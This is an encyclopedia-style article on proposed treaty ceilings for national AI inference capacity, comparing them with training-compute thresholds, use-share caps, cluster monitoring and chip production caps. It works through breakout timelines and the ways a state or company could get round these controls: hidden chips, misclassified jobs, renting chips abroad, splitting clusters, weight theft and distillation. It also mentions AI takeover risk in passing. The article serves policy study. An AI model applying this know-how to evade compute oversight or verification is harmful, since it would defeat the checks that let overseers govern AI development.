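# Treaty limits on national AI inference capacity

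## Training compute, inference compute and why treaties began with training

A limit on national AI inference capacity would be a treaty ceiling on the total computing power that a state may have for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. No such ceiling is in force. Most proposals for an international AI agreement instead restrict the amount of computation that a developer may use to create a model. Both ideas belong to compute governance, the branch of AI policy that acts on the hardware behind AI systems ("compute" is short for computing power). Both depend on the difference between creating a model, called training, and running it, called inference.

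### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems, and training adjusts them step by step until the model's output comes close to what its developer wants. Inference means running the finished model to produce output for customers, the developer's own research or a state. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy can run the model without training it.

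Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so largely the same chips do both. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a dataset from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, describes developers using large fleets of AI chips to do research, train models and run them in products. Contracts may prevent developers from switching some chips between these uses. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run some OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the model's developer may lack the operational control to switch those machines to research.

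Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word. Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. The speed of prefill is therefore limited mainly by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

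During decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token the chip must fetch the weights again, along with stored results from the conversation so far, and it does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so the main limit is how fast it can read its memory. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 passes through the weights, while a prompt of the same length may need only one. Operators reduce this repeated reading by answering many users in the same pass, though memory usually remains the bottleneck. Two chips with equal arithmetic speed can therefore serve different numbers of users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips could run, and the estimate accordingly starts from the supply of memory.

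### A total and a rate

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic done. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip can do it. The two are related like distance and speed, and a treaty could limit either.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip the field uses as a yardstick, has a specified peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Training runs reach only part of the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training on a closely related chip. At 30%, 10,000 H100s would need about 195 days for the run, and 100,000 would need less than 20.

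Both developers have used the same total compute, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would treat them alike. A ceiling on installed capacity would distinguish them, since one has ten times the FLOP/s of the other. It would also still apply after training ended, when the larger fleet could do roughly ten times as much inference.

### Why governance began with training

The classic statement of the case for governing AI through hardware dates from February 2024. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted chips with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Chips are physical objects, and the paper gave them four useful properties:

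- They are detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand one over.
- They are quantifiable.
- Their supply chain is extremely concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating several key steps.

All four properties describe hardware regardless of its use, and the paper discussed large-scale training and deployment together. Treaties began with training partly because of how compute was used at the time. Leading models came from a few very large training runs that only a handful of companies could afford, so a regulator could hope to know about each one. Inference was scattered over millions of small requests, most of them harmless. Timing also mattered, because there are no final weights to copy until a run finishes. Until then, control over the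 chips still amounts to control over the model, but afterwards the model can spread as a file.

A developer can also calculate a training run's FLOP count before starting it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers adopted training thresholds mainly because they offer an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats the number as an initial filter. The two best-known laws used it that way. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. Neither law prohibited training runs of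 any size, but treaty proposals adopted the same unit to set limits on them.

Training runs quickly outgrew those numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the American figure and fifty times the European one. Larger runs may well have taken place since without being listed, because developers of closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

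A legislature can revise an outdated threshold, but three other changes are harder to address because they reduce how much anyone can infer from a training run of any size about what a developer or a state can do.

### Longer computation on each question

Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write long working before they answer. A user or the developer can let such a model work longer on a hard problem, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. This improves its performance on many tasks without changing its weights. The extra computation is inference, so a count of training FLOP excludes it.

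Inference compute does not substitute for training compute at a fixed rate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* gives an example of such a substitution but calls it purely illustrative, and warns that the rate could differ between tasks and applications. Whether the effect is large enough to defeat training thresholds is disputed.

The same development has blurred the line between training and inference. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing those attempts is inference. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy", so they assume it uses a smaller share of the chips' peak speed than ordinary training does. An inspector who watched only the pattern of work on the chips could find it hard to tell training from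 inference.

### Agents that do research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. Laboratories now use agents to build the next generation of models, which makes inference an input to AI development.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

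Running time is a poor guide to what agents accomplish. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. It also reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Still, the company considers the figures consistent with its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. If that impression is right, a state that kept every training run below a threshold could still develop a better model sooner by running more agents on the chips it already had.

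The same document gives an example of how readily compute can be reallocated. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This shift was between training workloads at one company, so it is not direct evidence that compute would move from training to inference. OpenAI nonetheless concludes more generally that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

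### Models acquired without the original training

A developer or a state can also obtain a capable model without training it, for example by stealing the weights. The thief then needs only chips to run the copy.

The other route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains much of the stronger model's ability. This still takes a training run, but possibly a much smaller one than the stronger model needed. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models in a distillation campaign. Claude produced its side of those exchanges through inference, on chips that Anthropic was paying for.

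The savings from such copying are uncertain. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, but MiniMax was also not working at the frontier, which may explain part of the gap. Denain and Wu expected followers to use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs, because they can skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax fitted this prediction, but Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did not. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu judged the evidence inconclusive.

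### How developers divide their compute

The choice between limiting training and limiting capacity matters because AI developers also use much of their compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development (which includes training) and inference for its users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

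For three other companies Epoch AI has compiled spending figures:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | about 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | about 5% |

The Chinese companies' numbers come from their stock-market listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic has since filed for its own listing. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers. The share spent on serving customers appears to have fallen from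 40% in 2025, but the two figures come from different sources and may use different accounting.

The runs that a training threshold would count take up a small share of research compute spending. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The shares of FLOP would differ from these shares of spending, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

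The accounts also understate inference, if inference means all running of finished models. Companies mostly count only the cost of serving customers as inference. When an agent writes code for a researcher, or a model generates training data, the cost can appear under research. Cloud companies' own use of the models also complicates the count. Epoch AI thinks the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and probably fall outside OpenAI's disclosed total. If inference used half of OpenAI's fleet, adding the full quarter would raise its share to 60%.

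The five best-equipped Western developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic rate. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

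Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares such figures with a world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were in operation, and the five medians add up to about 38% of them. If it is six months, closer to 12 million were in operation, and the share was just over half. OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15% of the chips in operation worldwide. Its share is growing because its compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled.

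The likely users of the remainder include smaller language-model companies, people running models whose weights anyone can download, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on social media. A ceiling on a state's total AI capacity would count those chips too, although many have never run a frontier model.

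## Kinds of compute limit and what a national ceiling would add

Proposals called compute caps restrict different things, and most would let a state keep adding chips. A hypothetical state can illustrate the differences. It has AI chips equivalent to one million H100s, and its government wants the equivalent of two million.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Could the state double its chips? |
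|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | The FLOP that may go into one training run or one model | Yes |
| Per-system rate limit | The FLOP/s at which one AI system may run | Yes, if it runs more systems rather than faster ones |
| Cluster monitoring rule | Unmonitored groups of chips above a given size | Yes, if it opens the new ones to inspection |
| Use-share limit | The fraction of compute that may go to a given purpose | Yes, if it keeps to the proportions |
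| Production cap | The number of new AI chips made each year | Yes, if it can buy enough of them |
| Capacity ceiling | The total AI computing capacity installed in, or controlled by, a state | No, if the ceiling is below two million |

### Limits on a single model

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a limit on the computation used to train an AI system, although its title suggests a limit on hardware. States would ban AI systems above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those between a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the moratorium threshold. They would review the thresholds at least once a year, because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. They would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft does not limit how many chips they may have.

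Miotti's ban covers developing, possessing and using a system. A state that ran a stolen model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore break the treaty even if it had trained nothing. But the ban would not limit how many chips a state could own, so other states would have to find out which model it was running before they could object.

Other drafts set the same kind of limit at different levels. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended 10²⁴ FLOP as a starting point. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, Bilge would have a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would set a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used twenty times the higher threshold. None of these thresholds depends on how many chips the developer's country has.

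In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, for example 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The inference cap applies to each model separately, not to a country's total capacity. Any model that exceeds either cap falls into his strictest tier, which he would prohibit until states agreed to lift the caps.

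To measure a model's inference rate, Aguirre would add up the computation behind each new output and divide it by the time since the previous one. The sum covers everything that could have changed the output, including work by other AI models. Under this definition, a team of agents that pass results to one another would probably count as one system, while copies of a model answering unrelated users would count separately. He also offers a shortcut, using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model, but this would overstate the rate wherever a cluster serves many unrelated users.

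An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 101,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would be enough. At the 16-bit rate, OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could support 17 systems running at the limit, and a state with ten million could support about a hundred. Aguirre wants to keep any one AI from becoming too powerful or working too quickly. A rate limit might achieve that, but a state could still run as many such systems as it had chips for.

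### Rules for clusters and chip production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

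To enforce these thresholds, the draft regulates chips directly. Any group of chips with more arithmetic speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can monitor. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second. States would have 120 days to find all groups above this limit and move them into declared facilities.

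Scher and colleagues based the number 16 partly on their training thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical. Aguirre proposes a similar rule with a much higher threshold. Closely connected clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

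Neither rule restricts the number of clusters. Under the MIRI draft, a state with ten million H100s in declared facilities would comply as long as inspectors could establish what the chips were doing. If they could not, the chips would have to stay off until verification improved, which would reduce the state's usable capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has to start before anyone trains a sufficiently dangerous model. They write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

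Under an optional provision in the same draft, an executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The draft gives no figure for the cap, but it would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion in approved uses. Its purpose is to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and quickly turns its permitted capacity to forbidden uses.

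A production cap can hold the world's total computing capacity steady without limiting it directly. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, each lasts five years, and 4 million wear out every year. If chipmakers may produce only 4 million a year, new chips only replace old ones. But the cap doesn't determine who gets them. Under the MIRI draft, sales between member states have a presumption of approval, so a rich member could buy most of each year's output and expand while the others shrank. To turn the production cap into national ceilings, the members would also have to agree on how to divide the chips.

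### Limiting research instead of capacity

Use-share limits have attracted more interest in 2026 than limits on total hardware. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests such limits for American companies. Each company would use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes. The remaining 5% could go to capabilities research, which makes models more capable.

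The publication rule exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of perhaps 5% and raise it once the rules worked. It also notes that a customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, since chips that customers did not need would have to sit idle.

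Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this approach into a fuller proposal in November, and it is now the main rival to a capacity ceiling. They would set a maximum for capabilities research and let companies move the rest of their compute to customers, safety research and monitoring. Their example company changes its allocation like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
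|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, either because of rounding or because the example separately counts the customer inference that feeds back into training. Including that inference, capabilities work takes 66% of compute before the change and 20% after. The company would also run about 2.7 times as much customer inference on the same chips, so this policy increases the activity that an inference ceiling would restrict.

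The 20% is only an illustration. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by one year. The term refers to a period of very fast progress in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more durable agreement, such as MIRI's. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

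Larsen and Dean's cap relies on verified compute allocation disclosures. A company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours used and, where relevant, the model and data. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the share of compute used for each purpose, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. So does internal inference that supports such work, such as running agents that write code for a new model.

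Companies would have strong reasons to misclassify jobs or do the research on someone else's chips. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With further auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

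The auditor also needs to know how many chips the company has. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI development requires a verified inventory as well as a verified allocation, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Suppose a company declares one million H100-equivalents and gives 15% of them to capabilities research, but hides another 100,000 that it uses only for that research. Its real capabilities share is almost 23%. Enforcing a share limit on every company in a country would therefore require much of the same counting as enforcing a national ceiling.

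The two limits have different effects when the number of chips grows. If a company with one million H100-equivalents used 66% of them for capabilities work, a 15% cap would cut the number used for that work from 660,000 to 150,000. If its fleet then quadrupled to four million in a year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, the cap would allow 600,000. That is far below the 2.64 million it would have used without the cap, but nearly as many as it used before the cap.

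How much this matters depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, a cut from 66% to 15% would slow progress to about 51% of its earlier pace. Once the fleet had quadrupled, the pace would recover to 96%. The slowdown would probably be larger at first, because AI agents now do some of the labour and run on the same capped chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes an absolute cap on total research compute, which would not loosen as the fleet grew, with a progressive tax below it and a limit on each training run as a backstop.

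There is also disagreement about where the compute should go. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a regulator can get chips for safety research by taking them from customers or from capabilities research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking chips from customers, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the model cannot show what a much longer slowdown would achieve. The result still counts against sending most of the freed compute to customers, as Larsen and Dean's example does.

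Some related proposals restrict compute only under certain conditions, or restrict models instead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would encourage companies to move resources from automated AI research into inference and new applications, but only after the research had passed a set risk threshold. Another proposal would let companies use only models that are several months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as about equal to this or slightly better and, leaving politics aside, favors having both.

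### A ceiling on a whole state

AI Futures Project classifies proposals partly by whether they act on the supply of compute or its allocation, and whether they set a percentage or an absolute amount. In those terms, a capacity ceiling is an absolute maximum on each state's supply. Miotti's treaty, Aguirre's caps, the chip rules in MIRI's draft and Larsen and Dean's proposal all lack one. The country quotas in the 2025 US export rules came closer, but they limited a country's imports rather than its total supply.

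*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an international agreement that deliberately omits a ceiling. The agreement would monitor data centres while their capacity continued to grow. Technicians would modify chips so that they could do only inference, and all AI research would be public. AI Futures Project accepts that this could leave the world with a large stock of chips, and that AI progress could be very fast if the agreement then collapsed. To guard against this, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", the threat that other states would quickly destroy a violator's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether other states would notice a violation in time, because even a few days' delay could be too long.

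Arms control has precedents for both kinds of limit. Scher and colleagues compare their training thresholds to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. They also cite the START treaty of 1991, which allowed each superpower 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A capacity ceiling would resemble START because it would limit how much inference capacity a state has, rather than the size of any single use.

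The ceiling would therefore restrict how much inference a state could do at one time, whether it had trained its models, downloaded them or stolen them. Inspectors would not have to decide which jobs counted as capabilities research, but a ceiling alone would let a government use the permitted chips however it liked. A state with a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents could use them all for capabilities research, while a state with five million and a 15% limit on the share used for that research could use only 750,000. Negotiators could adopt both limits, but those worried mainly about faster AI development might get more from the share limit than from the ceiling, at least until the second state's fleet grew by a third.

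### What would count towards the ceiling

A treaty that limited capacity "installed in, or controlled by" a state would have to specify which chips those words cover. A ceiling meant to prevent breakout has to include idle chips, because a state can switch them on whenever it wants. MIRI's draft goes further and treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. The word "installed" could exempt chips still in warehouses. At the end of 2025, a ceiling on installed capacity alone would have missed the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold but that were probably not yet in operation.

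If idle chips count toward the total under a share limit, a company can raise its research allowance by keeping old hardware that it never uses. With a 15% cap, every 100,000 idle H100-equivalents would permit another 15,000 for capabilities research.

Chips that a state rents abroad are harder to assign. Suppose a government rents 100,000 H100s in a neighbouring country. A territorial rule would count them toward the neighbour's ceiling, and the renter could escape its own ceiling by renting abroad instead of building data centres at home. A rule based on control would count them toward the renter's ceiling, although the neighbour could cut off access or seize the chips in a crisis. The treaty could count them toward both ceilings, since either state might end up using the chips. The national totals would then add up to more than the world's capacity, and negotiators dividing a fixed global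 amount would have to correct for the double counting.

MIRI's draft agreement assigns responsibility mostly by territory, with each state responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction. States outside the agreement may still rent chips in member states, under monitoring, unless the members forbid it.

The same question arises when a foreign company owns chips on a state's soil. The owner may be able to disable them remotely, but the host physically holds them and could take them over. Counting them towards the host's ceiling is safer if the concern is what a government could do after leaving the treaty, but it would give small countries a reason to refuse foreign data centres, because each one would use up some of their allowance. Aguirre's example of an American pause defines jurisdiction much more broadly. The US government would ask for compliance from any company that is based in the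 United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Under such a rule, a single data centre could be subject to the rules of the country where it stands, its owner's country and the country where its chips were made.

Because the same chips can do training and inference, a ceiling that covered only inference would be easy to evade. A state could declare half its chips as training hardware and switch them to inference after the inspectors left. Inspectors would also have to classify reinforcement learning, which mixes the two. Larsen and Dean count the model's practice attempts as internal inference, but those attempts are part of making a new model. Counting all AI chips regardless of use would be simpler. An exception could apply to chips that can physically do only one of the two jobs, if Plan A's modifications or MIRI's suggested limits on the connections between chips proved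 hard to reverse.

Consumer devices matter because there are so many of them. If ten million households each had a gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's speed, they would together equal one million H100s, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Superintelligence Labs. A government could not easily use them as a data centre, since they belong to different people and communicate over slow home connections. A treaty could leave nearly all of them out of the count by exempting groups of chips below MIRI's 16-H100 threshold. It would then need MIRI's ban on splitting up clusters to evade the count, because 10,000 groups of 16 H100s have as much capacity as one data centre with 160,000.

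A fixed exemption would also grow more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen threefold each year. They point out that if this continued, the monitoring threshold would have to fall just as fast. After three years it would drop from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, and the rule would start to cover ordinary people's computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

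## The argument for limiting total capacity

The case for capping a state's total number of AI chips depends on four claims: the more inference a state can run, the more AI can do for it; chips that run models can also train them; inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing; and governments can find a limit low enough to reduce the danger but high enough for states to accept.

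### More inference makes AI more useful

A state with more chips can run more copies of a model at once, or let each copy work longer on its task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run millions of copies of it. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each copy needs 100 times more computation per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Chips that could run a million copies could then run 10,000. A capacity ceiling would limit the number of copies multiplied by the computation each one uses, and leave the state to choose between many copies that work briefly and a few that work longer.

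Longer work on each task is also why Ord doubts training thresholds. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the second model but not the first. Someone could also use 100,000 times more inference on a few important tasks without paying for it on every request. OpenAI's o3 model could already use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

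Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the argument against benchmark data during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team. The analysis compared models' scores with the number of tokens they used and the compute used to train them. For models from every period in the data, extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains until scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

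One comparison shows how much extra inference can make up for less training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a tenfold cut in training compute would take 10 to 100 times more inference.

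Ord's example needs three such tenfold savings. If each saving takes 14 times more inference, all three take about 3,000 times more. If each takes 25 times more, the total is about 16,000. His figure of 10,000 lies between the two, so the data is consistent with his exchange rate. But the data casts doubt on whether anyone could keep substituting inference for training that far before the scores level off. Ord accepts much of this. He writes that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of compute can exceed, and that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He would adjust training thresholds rather than abandon them.

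The substitution also seems to work worst on hard tasks. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that each additional token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service problems, the smaller model gained more per token. This compares only two models, though the pattern across the other benchmarks was broadly similar.

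Diminishing returns from running a model longer on a single question weaken the case for a ceiling less than they weaken Ord's case against thresholds. A government that wants to search 10,000 programs for security flaws can assign a copy of the model to each one. Doubling its chips would roughly double the number of programs it could search in a week, even if running one copy twice as long on the same program achieved little.

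Falling costs are a bigger problem. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The estimate is shaky, since a weighted average that leaves out one extreme case gives 27-fold. Part of the fall also comes from better chips, which a ceiling would count. But if even a tenfold improvement a year came from better models and software, a state with a fixed number of chips could do ten times as much of the same work after a year. A ceiling would keep a state's AI output lower than it could otherwise have been, but that output could still grow.

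### Chips for inference can do training

Training and inference use largely the same chips, so a state with enough inference capacity has the hardware for a large training run. The time it would need to complete one can be calculated.

One million H100s have a combined peak of about 10²¹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If training reaches 40% of that peak, they deliver about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, then takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days. The same calculation gives these times for other fleets and other runs:

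| Chips switched to training | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's proposed limit) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's proposed limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 145 days | 289 days |
| 1 million H100s | 42 minutes | 15 days | 29 days |
| 10 million H100s | 4 minutes | 35 hours | 69 hours |

A large state could plausibly have a million H100s, since several companies each have more than that already. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027.

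The 15-day estimate is for a state that already has everything else it needs. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections. Chips that serve customers can be spread across many sites, and a state with a million H100s in fifty cities could not join them into one cluster within two weeks. The state would also need training data, software that keeps a million chips working together when some of them fail, and engineers who know how to run it. If it trained with 8-bit numbers, it might finish sooner.

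The calculation also covers only the final run, which accounts for about a tenth of research compute spending at a developer like OpenAI. If a state had to do the other research in the same proportion, the whole project would occupy its million chips for about five months. A state that had copied another developer's methods could skip much of this research, so the 15-day estimate best fits a government that had prepared long before leaving the treaty.

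Engineers might be able to make it impractical to switch a data centre from inference to training. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that limits on the bandwidth between chips could make a data centre extremely inefficient for training. His group's Plan A would have separate data centres for inference and for training. If the limits held, a state could run as much inference as it liked without getting closer to a large training run, and there would be less need for a ceiling on total capacity.

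If a state expelled the inspectors, how long the limits held would depend on how quickly its engineers could replace the connections. Training also involves some inference, which the restricted chips could still do. Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification that would use these chips heavily. A developer lets a model use extra inference to produce better answers, trains a new model to give those answers without the extra inference, and then repeats the process with the new model.

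DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In each round the program played 25,000 games, running its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. Within 72 hours AlphaGo Zero was winning by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055.

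All those games were inference. A state could generate equivalent training data for a language model on chips with slow connections, then send it to a much smaller training cluster. Ord doubts that the full method will carry over easily to language models. The gains might level off after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model, and as of October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had made it work. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the loop itself but found that cheap inference had put its preconditions in place. However, reinforcement learning already divides the work in a similar way, so bandwidth limits would probably slow a breakout without ruling it out.

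### A total is easier to check than a use

Inspectors enforcing a ceiling have to know how many chips a state has. Enforcing a training threshold or a use-share limit also requires knowing what the chips are doing, which is harder to determine now that training involves so much inference.

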